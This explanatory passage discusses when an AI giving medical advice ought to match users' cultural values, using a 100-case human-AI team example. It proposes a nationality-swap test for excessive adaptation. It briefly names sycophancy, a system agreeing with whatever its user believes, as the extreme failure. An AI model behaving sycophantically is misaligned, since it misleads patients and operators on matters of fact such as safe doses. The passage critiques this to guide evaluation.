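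Some decisions have no correct answer independent of what people value. If a patient asks an AI to help weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, advice based on another culture's priorities has failed, even if every medical fact in it is right. In such cases, matching the patient's values more closely is part of giving good advice, provided that the system matches this patient's own values rather than a national average.

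On questions of fact, however, a system that shares its operators' assumptions may also share their errors. In the 100-case example, four more shared errors lowered the best possible score from 92 to 88. To keep the typical team's score of 84, the operator would have to settle 12 of the remaining 16 disagreements correctly, compared with 16 of 24 before. A better cultural fit could help the operator do this if it made the AI's reasons easier to understand, but not if it only made the operator like the system more. At the extreme, the system agrees with whatever its user believes, which is known as sycophancy.

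Developers can often adapt how a system communicates without changing its judgments of fact. A hospital might want an AI to address a consultant formally, send a correction privately or explain a risk in the patient's own language. The system can do all of this without adopting the consultant's view of which drug is safe. The hospital can test for excessive adaptation by changing the user's stated nationality while keeping the patient's details the same. The wording may reasonably change, but the recommended dose should not.
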